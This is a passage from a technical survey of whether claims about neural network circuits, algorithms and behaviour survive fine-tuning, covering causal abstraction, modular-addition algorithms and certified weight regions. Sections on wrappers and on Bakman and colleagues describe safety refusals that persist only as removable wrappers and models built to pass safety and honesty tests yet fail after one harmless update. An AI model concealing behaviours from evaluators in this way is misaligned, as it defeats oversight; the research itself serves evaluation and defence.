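Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections at every stage, so a circuit that had only grown would seem to have lost some of its parts. The distance that Chen and colleagues used would be large if every connection became twice as strong, even though no component or connection had left the circuit.

### Predicting the new circuit from the old weights

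If circuits change in a regular way, researchers might be able to predict the new one before the update. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, first run a very small trial fine-tuning, with 1% of the data and 1% of the usual learning rate. They then estimate each component's effect on the task after full fine-tuning as

E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔ)] · KΔ.

E(θ) is the component's effect under the current weights, Δ is the change in weights from the trial run, and K is how many times further full fine-tuning is expected to move the weights. S is the rate at which the effect changes as the weights change. The formula averages S at the current and predicted final weights, multiplies the average by the predicted weight change KΔ, and adds the result to E(θ). For example, if a component's effect were w² and the trial run moved w from 1 to 1.1, then K = 10 would give 1 +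 ½(2 + 4) × 1 = 4, which is the correct effect at w = 2.

On four tasks with Mistral-7B, the 50 most important components before fine-tuning included only 9 to 12 of the top 50 afterwards. The predicted list included 14 to 18. Two random lists would share about one, since the ranking covers more than 2,000 components. Both lists are far better than chance, but even the predicted list omitted most of the new top 50. The low overlap may exaggerate the change, because the top ten components accounted for almost 90% of the total estimated effect, and small changes could easily reorder the other forty.

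The prediction helped more when Chen, Zhu and Wang used it to decide which weights to train. On arithmetic, training the 20% of weights it ranked highest gave 98.8% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for weights selected from the old model and 43.8% for random ones. But they set the range of K for each task by checking which values best matched the fully fine-tuned model, so part of the advantage may depend on information that would be unavailable before a real update.

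*Navigating by Old Maps* describes a similar test in which old circuits did worse. Training only the 800 components in Mistral-7B's existing arithmetic circuit worked about as well as training 800 random components. Training the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning worked much better. These experiments test whether an old circuit shows where a model will learn, which is a stronger claim than that the circuit still works. A circuit could fail this test and still pass the kind that Prakash and colleagues used.

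### Capabilities hidden behind a wrapper

Fine-tuning can also remove a behaviour while leaving most of the mechanism behind it intact. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied this in small, controlled settings, including transformers built to run a known program. Fine-tuning rarely altered the models' underlying capabilities. The models usually learned a minimal change on top, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, that made a capability appear to have changed. When they fine-tuned the models again on a task that needed the hidden capability, it returned within a few training steps. Experiments with language models trained on simple stories supported the same conclusion.

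The |x1 − x2| network shows why recovery can be so fast. Suppose an update sets the outgoing weights of units 1 and 2 to zero. The output is then always 0, but the units still compute the two differences. Suppose the network is then retrained with a learning rate of 0.25 and half the squared error as the loss. On (3, 1), the output should be 2 and unit 1 outputs 2, so the gradient of its outgoing weight is (0 − 2) × 2 = −4. One step raises this weight from 0 to 1. A second step, on (1, 3), raises unit 2's outgoing weight from 0 to 1 in the same way. After training on only two examples, the network again computes |x1 − x2| for every permitted input.

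After the update, unit 1 still computes how far x1 exceeds x2, but the network no longer outputs the distance between its inputs. The claim about mechanism therefore survives while the claim about function fails, so a change in behaviour does not show that the mechanism has gone. The reverse happened in the Pythia models, where behaviour stayed stable while heads exchanged roles.

A wrapper can also hide a mechanism from the usual circuit tests, which measure effects on the output. While the outgoing weights are zero, replacing unit 1's activation doesn't change the output, so a search for circuits would find none. A probe on the hidden units would still find both differences. After an update that seems to remove a capability, researchers therefore need to examine the activations or test whether the model relearns the task faster than a model that never had the capability.

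The same applies to safety training. If a model refuses harmful requests only because of a wrapper, the claim that it refuses them may be true when developers test the model but false after a later update. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could unintentionally remove such a wrapper, even by fine-tuning on a task that seems unrelated to safety.

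## Claims about the algorithm a network implements

In the Pythia models, attention heads swapped functions during pretraining, while the overall procedure for the John-and-Mary task stayed much the same. We can't say whether a claim about such a procedure survives a weight update until we know what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm.

### Causal abstraction

One precise answer is causal abstraction: a change inside the network must have the same effect as the matching change in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard state the condition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* as

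τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every permitted intervention i.

L is the network and H is the algorithm, each described as a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. An intervention i overrides some of these rules, for example by fixing the value of unit 2 at 3, and Lᵢ is the network with that override in place. Run computes the value of every variable. The map τ translates network states into algorithm states, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The equation holds when changing the network, running it and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the change and running the altered algorithm.

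The original |x1 − x2| network passes. Its algorithm has the variables A = relu(x1 − x2) and B = relu(x2 − x1) and outputs A + B. The map pairs A with unit 1 and B with unit 2. On the input (3, 1), the units hold 2 and 0. If we set unit 2 to 3, the network outputs 5. The matching intervention on the algorithm sets B to 3, which also gives 2 + 3 = 5.

Unit 2 holds the value 3 on another input, (2, 5). An interchange intervention gives a variable the value it takes on a different input. The distances for the two inputs are 2 and 3, so neither input produces an output of 5 by itself. The match is therefore evidence about how the network gets its answers as well as which answers it gives.

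Large networks allow too many interventions to test them all, so researchers sample pairs of inputs and copy the variable's value from one to the other. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The test is approximate because it covers only the sampled pairs and compares only outputs.

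In trained networks, a variable of an algorithm rarely has units of its own. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm for this task compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no grouping of units that matched this algorithm, but they did find a match after rotating the activations of a layer.

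An alignment map φ generalizes this. It converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. To intervene, researchers apply φ, swap the variable's coordinates, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. A method called distributed alignment search finds φ by training it until the outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, compare three classes of map:

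- identity maps, under which each variable must have its own group of units
- orthogonal linear maps, which are rotations and reflections
- reversible neural networks, which can bend the space of activations in complicated ways

### The same map or some map

The claim that a network runs algorithm H can mean that one particular map φ works, or that some map in a permitted class Φ works. If S(H, φ) is the set of weight settings at which φ works, the looser claim has the survival set

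S(H, Φ) = the union of S(H, φ) over all φ in Φ.

A frozen check tests the claim about one map by repeating the swaps on the new weights with the old φ. A refit check tests the looser claim by searching the class of maps again on the new weights.

Sun and Toneva define essentially the same union, which they call the implementations of an interpretation. Its size depends on how much the algorithm specifies and how many maps the class contains. If the algorithm is a complete description of the circuit and the class contains only one map, the only implementation is that circuit. If the algorithm specifies only the network's outputs and the class contains every map, every circuit with those outputs is an implementation. Making an algorithm claim less specific can therefore enlarge its survival set.

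Sometimes the new map can be derived from the old one without a search. Suppose an update multiplies a layer's activations by an invertible matrix G and changes the next layer to compensate. Undoing G and then applying the old map φ gives a new map that works exactly as well. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states the general rule that an abstraction carries over to a reparameterized model by composing it with the map between the two models. It adds that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

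When G is unknown, as it usually is after fine-tuning, the verdict can depend on the class of maps. For example, after the fourth update to the |x1 − x2| network, the units compute h1 = relu(x1 − x2), h2 = relu(x2) and h3 = relu(x1), and the output is 2h1 + h2 − h3. If we again take the input (3, 1) and swap in the value of B from (2, 5), the algorithm still predicts 5.

| Where the map places B | Activations before the swap | Activations after the swap | Output |
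|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 (the old map) | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 5, 3) | 6 |
| Units 2 and 3 together | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 5, 2) | 7 |
| The direction (1, 1, −1), after a rotation | (2, 1, 3) | (3, 2, 2) | 6 |
| The coordinate h1 + h2 − h3, with h1 and h3 held fixed | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 4, 3) | 5 |

The last map works for every swap because h1 is still A, h1 + h2 − h3 is B, and the output is their sum.

The rotation fails because the directions that read A and B are not perpendicular. Moving the activations along (1, 1, −1) raises B from 0 to 3 as intended, but it also raises h1, and therefore A, from 2 to 3. No other rotation gives an exact match. A researcher who searched only orthogonal maps would conclude that the network no longer implements the algorithm exactly, even though a search over all invertible linear maps would find an exact match.

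### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

The algorithm can also be described at different levels of detail. The best example is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59 and described two procedures.

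The clock procedure, which earlier work had identified, has three steps:

1. Place each number on a circle, with a at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/p, and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie.
2. Add the two angles. This requires multiplication, because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

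The pizza procedure starts with the same circle but then averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The network then works out which slice of the circle the average falls in, and each candidate's score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

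The pizza procedure needs absolute values rather than multiplication, and relu units can compute absolute values easily, but the score shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. On the 12-hour dial with k = 1, the correct answer to 10 + 3 scores 1 under the clock procedure and 0.26 under the pizza procedure. For 1 + 7, the two points are opposite each other, so their average is at the centre and every candidate scores 0 under the pizza procedure.

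A single circle works poorly for two numbers that are opposite each other on it. Networks therefore use several circles with different values of k, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network they called Model A, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

Model A attended equally to every input position, while Model B had ordinary, trainable attention. On each of Model A's isolated circles, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula about 75%. A second measure runs from 0, when the correct answer's score depends only on the difference between a and b, to 1, when that difference explains none of the score's variation. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. On this evidence, the two networks run different algorithms,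 and an update that turned one into the other would make the earlier claim about its algorithm false.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the answer is the only number that appears in every set.

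A neuron that responds to x as cos(2πfx/n) can take the place of one remainder. With n = 66 and f = 11, its response repeats every six numbers, so it is the same for 0, 6, 12 and so on. With n = 67, which is prime, no exact repetition is possible, but the response to 6 is still 0.996 times the response to 0. Numbers that produce nearly the same response form what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Adding up the evidence from neurons with different frequencies f gives the correct answer the highest score.

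They also prove how few frequencies this takes. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other by more than δm whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for n = 59 and eight are enough for n = 5,900. In trained clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of n. In many of these networks, replacing every neuron with fitted sine curves left the accuracy unchanged.

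So far the disagreement could be about how much detail to include, with clock and pizza as two ways of carrying out one plan. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock circuit does not occur naturally in practice. They examined a group of neurons with the same frequency in a clock model that Zhong and colleagues had released. Over 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs lay in two dimensions, where the inputs formed the same filled disc as in the pizza model. Across 703 trained networks, the inputs that activated each neuron most had almost the same distribution in both architectures.

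The measured difference between Models A and B is still there, because the output scores of one depend much more on a − b than those of the other. The newer work disputes what causes it. The verdict on each claim depends on its level of detail:

| Claim | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| It outputs (a + b) mod 59 | True | True |
| It runs an approximate remainder algorithm | True | True |
| It places numbers on circles and combines the points | True | True |
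| It adds the angles, as in the clock procedure | False | True for Zhong and colleagues, false for Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| The correct answer's score hardly depends on a − b | False | Roughly true |

An update that changed Model A into Model B would leave the first three claims true. Whether "the algorithm" had survived would depend on which of these claims was meant.

Sun and Toneva measure this kind of partial agreement without specifying an algorithm. For each of two models, they generate variants by altering components that play no part in the task. They measure similarity by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into another. If the models share an algorithm, a variant of one should be about as similar to the other model as to its own original. The score is 1 when this comparison cannot distinguish the models and 0 when it always can.

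Of six procedures for checking a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10, the four that sort the numbers scored an average of 0.43 when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the two that count. On the John-and-Mary task, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with one another, Pythia models scored 0.92 with one another, and the score across the two families was 0.13. This matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The same comparison could be run on a model before and after an update to indicate whether its algorithm had changed, even if nobody knew what the algorithm was. The original circuit would have to be known first.

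### Several algorithms in one network

Several answers may be correct even when the algorithm and the class of maps are precisely described. Méloux and colleagues examined an exclusive-or network with two hidden layers of three units each and found 85 different circuits that perfectly reproduced the whole network's outputs. On average, they found 535.8 consistent ways to assign logic gates to the neurons in each circuit. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every interchange intervention.

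As the width of the hidden layers increased from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped being statistically significant beyond four gates.

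The problem remains even if only linear maps are allowed. After its fourth update, the |x1 − x2| network also runs an algorithm that computes the larger and smaller inputs and subtracts the smaller from the larger. The larger is h1 + h2, the smaller is h3 − h1, and their difference is 2h1 + h2 − h3, which is the output. If we swap in the larger number from (2, 5) while the network processes (3, 1), the algorithm gives 5 − 1 = 4, and so does the network.

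This second algorithm did not fit before the update. The original network had the same activations on (3, 1) and (4, 2), so no map could have recovered whether the larger number was 3 or 4. A researcher who refitted only the first algorithm would correctly report that the claim had survived, but would not discover that the rival second algorithm now fits too.

Researchers know less about how common rival explanations are in language models, because they cannot list every candidate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) changed the input statistics of a fixed task and found structurally different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. These circuits were functionally interchangeable, so they may be different samples of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) changed the researcher's analysis choices and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal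 Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Choosing the simplest explanation helps only sometimes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rate them equally. Two research teams could therefore start with different correct explanations of the same network and disagree about whether "its algorithm" survived a weight update.

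### When every algorithm fits

The problem becomes total if the class contains every possible map. Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
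4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can do the computation itself. Each input produces different activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the input, put the correct value of each variable into its coordinate, and store everything else in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the map can turn the altered coordinates back into activations that make the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

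When a refit check leaves the map unrestricted, a perfect map exists after any update that preserves the five conditions, whatever happened inside the network. A perfect map also exists for every rival algorithm that solves the task. A network that runs the algorithm must produce the algorithm's outputs, so among networks that meet the first four conditions, the survival set of the algorithm claim is exactly the set of networks that solve the task. Passing the check therefore shows nothing beyond what a test of the outputs would show.

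An existence theorem does not guarantee that training will find the map, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on Pythia models for a version of the John-and-Mary task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a reversible network as the map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the map must have learned it. Their inability also violates the theorem's fifth condition, so the theorem does not cover them.

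In the same experiments, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. On the task of comparing two pairs, accuracy for one simple algorithm, which just copies the first object into a variable, stayed near 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the reversible network was too small to extract it.

A frozen check is harder to pass by accident because the old map is not refitted to the new weights. But if that map was close to a lookup table for the old activations, it may fail after a slight shift in them, and the failure would be weak evidence that the algorithm had changed.

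### Which maps to allow

One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the view that networks store the variables they use as directions. The Pythia experiments give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became more accurate as the model learned the task, from about training step 3,000, while an eight-layer reversible network used as the map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify it formally. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

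Linear maps can also be too strict or too lenient. Some small recurrent networks, for example, record a symbol's position by the size of its vector, which no linear map captures. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can join causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tests, a map that was somewhat more flexible than usual made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

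Another option is to fix the map's complexity before the update and use the same limit afterwards. As a control, the same test can be run on a randomly initialized copy of the network. If maps of the permitted size also align the algorithm with that copy, the test is too lenient to count as evidence. Testing the map on new inputs, such as unfamiliar names, provides a second control. In the Pythia experiments, maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training, so the size of the smallest map that works could also be informative. If a one-layer map was enough before an update and only an eight-layer map works afterwards, the algorithm has at least become harder to find.

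*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends further restrictions. The map should assign separate groups of parts to separate variables, the test should penalize maps that ignore real causal influences, and researchers should intervene on several variables at once to catch interactions. According to the paper, these steps reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

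The last reply is to stop looking for one true algorithm and require only that an explanation predict and control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues consider this a reasonable position. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept even complicated maps as genuine implementations, because each map specifies exactly how to intervene to get a given result. Researchers can easily recheck a claim of this kind after an update by applying the old map to the new weights, making the swap, and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

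Geiger, Harding and Icard do not think this is enough for every purpose, though. An arbitrary map may allow perfect control of the network on the inputs used to find it but give no guidance about new inputs or the effects of further training. Predicting what a network will do after fine-tuning requires some account of how it learns, which a map from one fixed set of weights to an algorithm does not include.

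## Claims about input-output behaviour

A behaviour claim concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so it avoids the problem of rival algorithms and maps. It survives every function-preserving reparameterization, such as a reordering of the units in a layer, and anyone who can run the network can look for counterexamples without seeing the weights. The weights still affect how long the claim stays true during further training, because the same training step can change two networks with identical outputs in different ways.

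### Three kinds of behaviour claim

Behaviour claims differ in which inputs they cover and how much error they tolerate:

- *Invariant:* a condition holds for every input in a stated range.
- *Average performance:* the expected error on a stated distribution of inputs is at most δ.
- *Absence of listed outputs:* for every pair (x, y) in a list O of forbidden answers, f(x) ≠ y. The pair might be a harmful request and an answer that fulfils it.

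An update can make one kind of claim false while others remain true. Raising unit 1's outgoing weight to 1.2 in the |x1 − x2| network meant that swapping the inputs could change the output, so the invariant no longer held. The claim that the average error is below 0.5 still holds for random whole-number inputs from 0 to 10, where the average is about 0.36. The claim that the network never outputs 5 on (3, 1) also holds, because the output is 2.4.

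This also happens in trained networks. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) trained 42 small networks to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. A verification program had proved that each network never gives one particular piece of advice in a certain range of encounters. After ordinary retraining on new data, average accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 89.3%, but 5 of the 42 networks no longer passed the verification.

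The three kinds of claim also need different evidence. If the list of forbidden answers is finite and the network is deterministic, running it on every listed input shows whether the claim is true. A claim about average performance needs a random sample and a margin for sampling error. If a network errs on 5% of 1,000 random examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error rate below 9.8% with 99% confidence. An invariant over infinitely many inputs needs a proof, because no sample can cover them all.

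### True now and true after the next update

Whether a claim is true now and whether it will survive the next update are separate questions. Let U be an update rule that takes weights θ to U(θ), such as one step of gradient descent on a fixed dataset. The claim C will be true after the update if the current weights lie in

{θ : U(θ) ∈ S(C)}.

If C is a claim about behaviour, then for any function, the survival set S(C) contains either all of the weight settings that compute that function or none of them, whereas the set above can contain only some of them.

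For example, suppose a network with one input and two weights computes f(x) = w2w1x. The loss is half the squared error, the only training example is x = 1 with target y = 0, and the step size is 0.1. The gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight times the input.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (w1, w2) before the step | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Slope of f before the step | 1 | 1 |
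| Gradients for (w1, w2) | (1, 1) | (0.1, 10) |
| Weights after the step | (0.9, 0.9) | (9.99, −0.9) |
| Slope of f after the step | 0.81 | −8.991 |

Before the step, both networks compute f(x) = x, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. The claim "f is increasing" is true of both. After the same step on the same example, the claim is still true of network A but false of network B.

More generally, if the weights start at (a, 1/a) and the step size is η, the new slope is

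(a − η/a)(1/a − ηa).

With a step size of 0.1, the updated slope is positive only if the size of a is between about 0.32 and 3.16. With a step size of 0.001, network B's slope would fall only to about 0.90, so the claim would survive there too. Whether the claim survives therefore depends on the weights and the update rule, even when the function and the training data are fixed.

### Why output tests cannot certify robustness

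Bakman and colleagues prove a general version of this result for lists of forbidden answers. They call a network robust to a dataset V if it still avoids every forbidden answer after one gradient step on V, whatever the step size. A step size of zero leaves the weights unchanged, so a robust network must also avoid those answers before the update.

The theorem applies to any non-empty list and any non-empty dataset, under mild conditions. Given a robust network, there is another network with exactly the same outputs that gives a chosen forbidden answer after a single step. An evaluator who sees only outputs can't tell which of the two networks they are testing, even with unlimited queries.

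The proof writes the network's last linear layer as two linear layers, W2W1, and inserts an invertible matrix A and its inverse between them:

W2W1 = (W2A⁻¹)(AW1).

The product of the two layers' weights stays the same, so every output does too. In the example above, setting A = 10 turns network A into network B. A relu between the layers would rule out most choices of A, so the proof uses two layers with no nonlinearity between them. The proof also keeps the rest of the network frozen during the update.

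The matrix matters once training starts. Let x̄ be the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the network's error on it, and let M = AᵀA. After one gradient step of size η on half the squared error, the output on an input x₀ is

f(x₀) − η[(x̄ · x₀)W2M⁻¹W2ᵀ + (W1x̄) · M(W1x₀)] + η²(W2W1x̄)(x̄ · x₀).

The output before the step, f(x₀), doesn't depend on M, but the term in square brackets does. Choosing M can therefore set the output after the update without changing any output before it. With M = 100, η = 0.1 and every other quantity equal to 1, the formula gives network B's new slope, −8.991. If A only reorders or rotates the hidden units, M is the identity matrix and the step has the same effect as in the original network.

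In the one-input example, no choice of A gives a slope above 0.81 after the step. The proof that a step can reach any target value requires at least two hidden units and two inputs to the layer. The network must also make some error on the training data, since otherwise the gradient is zero. Finally, x̄ must not be perpendicular to x₀, and W1x̄ and W1x₀ must not lie on one line. Bakman and colleagues also prove that the number of forbidden answers one step can release grows linearly with the number of hidden parameters.

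They also showed with two language models that a model can pass standard tests of safety, honesty and privacy, then fail them after one training step on harmless data. They built these models to be fragile and do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. They think milder forms, such as failures after many harmless updates, may arise naturally.

The theorem therefore limits what an evaluator can predict from outputs alone, but it does not show that a typical model is about to fail. An evaluator who has the weights and knows the planned update can apply it to a copy and test the result, and anyone can repeat an output test after the update.

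The training objective can also determine whether networks with identical outputs diverge. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) studied classifiers whose final layer has one row of weights per class. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the class scores by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. Opazo made 45 paired comparisons of one-step updates in models trained on images or algorithmic tasks. When the training objective included a penalty on the total size of the rows, the original and shifted versions of a model received different updates. When Opazo subtracted the average row before computing the penalty, their predictions stayed aligned. The shifts were deliberately large, so the results don't show how much such differences matter in ordinary training.

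### Certified regions of weights

Developers can guarantee survival by keeping the new weights inside a region where they have already proved the claim. *Provably Safe Model Updates* uses this approach for average performance. Let φ measure the error on one example, with lower values being better. A connected region T that contains the current weights is a locally invariant domain if

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

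where E is the average over the task's data distribution. With φ = 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, δ = 0.1 guarantees at least 90% accuracy everywhere in the region.

A developer can then train with any algorithm on any new data. If a step would take the weights out of T, the developer projects them back by moving them to the nearest point in T. After several tasks, the weights have to stay in the region where all the tasks' domains overlap.

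The current weights alone form a valid domain, but one that permits no update, so the method searches for a large one. An exact search over all shapes is intractable. The main relaxation considers only boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit:

αᵢᴸ ≤ θᵢ ≤ αᵢᵁ.

For network B, the limits 5 ≤ w1 ≤ 15 and 0.05 ≤ w2 ≤ 0.15 guarantee a slope between 0.25 and 2.25. The gradient step alone would move the weights to (9.99, −0.9). Projection raises w2 to its lower limit of 0.05, which gives a slope of about 0.5. The claim "f is increasing" remains true, and the network still halves its error on the new example.

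In larger networks, interval bound propagation carries the limits forward layer by layer to calculate the range of possible outputs for each example. This takes at most four times as long as running the network normally. The method then alternates between enlarging the box and applying a penalty if the box allows too much error. The finished box must be checked separately, and the error measured on a finite sample must be far enough below δ to allow for sampling error.

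The calculated ranges contain every true value but are often too wide. Suppose a hidden unit's value h is between 1 and 3, the next layer computes 2h and h in separate units, and the output is their difference. The true output is h, which is always positive. Interval bound propagation treats the two units as independent and allows anything from 2 − 3 = −1 to 6 − 1 = 5, so it can't certify that the output is positive. The ranges become looser as the network gets deeper and wider, and limits on early layers contribute most to this. In a deep network, the method may have to freeze the early layers almost completely.

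A large box may also leave little room for useful learning. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize one pair of handwritten digits and then a second pair. With a box chosen only for its size, accuracy on the second pair was 0.20. The search had tended to widen the limits on weights that hardly affected the output. When the search used a small sample of the future data to identify the weights needed for the new task, accuracy rose to 0.73. The best result without such data was 0.39. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.25.

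The added computing time was moderate at this scale. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, 13 of which went into computing the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

The tests involved a small image network with two convolutional layers, a classifier on top of a larger image network, and linear classifiers applied to the outputs of frozen language models. The linear classifiers detected hate speech or classified sentiment, and the method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task while they learned from new datasets. Because the updates changed only the classifiers, the guarantees would not cover a change to the language models themselves. Nobody has shown that the method can certify updates to a whole language model.

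### Forbidden actions in reinforcement learning

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to claims about forbidden outputs. Its agents move around a small grid. A policy network assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the agent takes the most probable one. A labelling rule specifies which actions are unsafe, such as stepping into a hole. The claim is that the agent never chooses an unsafe action in any state of its original task.

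Anisimov and colleagues certify a box of weights using the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has k safe actions and their total probability exceeds k/(k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1). The unsafe actions together have less than 1/(k + 1), so the agent's top choice must be safe. A lower total is inconclusive. For example, if two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, their total is 0.60, and the top choice is safe even if a single unsafe action has the remaining 0.40. If the safe probabilities change to 0.38 and 0.23, their total rises to 0.61, but an unsafe action with 0.39 becomes the top choice.

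After each training step on a new task, the method clips every weight to its limits. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with holes, and the holes are in different places in the new task. The comparison included EWC, a common method that penalizes changes to weights important for the old task but sets no hard limit on those changes.

| Training method | Share of critical states with a safe choice, old task | Share of safe episodes, old task | Reward, new task |
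|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Clipping to a certified box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the agent still chose safely in 88% of critical states (those where at least one action is unsafe) but completed only 10% of episodes without an unsafe step. In a second game, it chose safely in 93% of critical states and completed every episode safely. An average over states is a poor guide to whether the agent will behave safely, because one bad choice on its usual route can make nearly every episode unsafe, while bad choices in states it never visits do no harm.

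The guarantee requires a finite set of states, a complete rule for unsafe actions and an original policy that already passes the test. The agent must also always take its most probable action, because random choices could occasionally be unsafe. The guarantee covers only the original task, so it does not show that the agent avoids the holes in their new positions. It also does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that performs well on the new task. On an 8 × 8 grid, performance on the new task dropped modestly.

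### Properties that hold for whole ranges of inputs

Invariants are harder to preserve because they cover every input in a range. Pham and Sun attach a certificate to each verified property. The certificate lists an interval for every neuron's activation, chosen so that if one layer's activations stay within their intervals, the next layer's do too, and if the last layer's do, the property holds. During retraining, their method adds examples from the property's input range, labelled by the old network, and penalizes activations that leave their intervals. If retraining still breaks a certificate, the method tries to verify the property again and, if that fails, adjusts the network's biases (the constants added to each neuron's input) to restore the property.

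The tests covered the aircraft networks, two image classifiers and a network that predicts income. The image properties require that small changes to any pixels in a selected image never change the label the classifier gives it. The income properties require that changing only a person's recorded gender never changes the prediction.

| Network | Verified properties | Kept by ordinary retraining | Kept with certificates | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with certificates |
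|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (42 networks) | 42 | 37 | 42 | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 25 | 0 | 25 | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| Small photographs | 25 | 0 | 25 | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Income prediction | 10 | 10 | 10 | 81.9% | 82.6% |

Ordinary retraining broke every property when the new data contained entirely different classes of images, and few or none when the new data resembled the old. The measured losses may be slightly too high, because the verifier overestimates the range of possible outputs and can fail to prove a property that is still true.

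Training with the added examples alone preserved 101 of the 102 properties. Only one network needed its biases adjusted, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. The added examples do not guarantee that a property will survive, so the network still has to pass verification after training. Unlike a locally invariant domain, this method offers no guarantee in advance, because the repair may fail. It is also limited by the verifier, and the largest network tested had about 4,600 neurons.

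Preserving the listed properties does not preserve the rest of the network's behaviour. Pham and Sun taught a network the ten digits in five successive pairs, and all 25 properties, which concerned images of 0 and 1, survived four rounds of retraining. At the end, the network recognized 64% of zeros, 78% of ones and more than 95% of eights and nines, the last pair taught, but none of the digits from 2 to 7. Keeping 20% of the old training data raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 89.5%, and all 25 properties still held.

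### Bounding the update or building in the property

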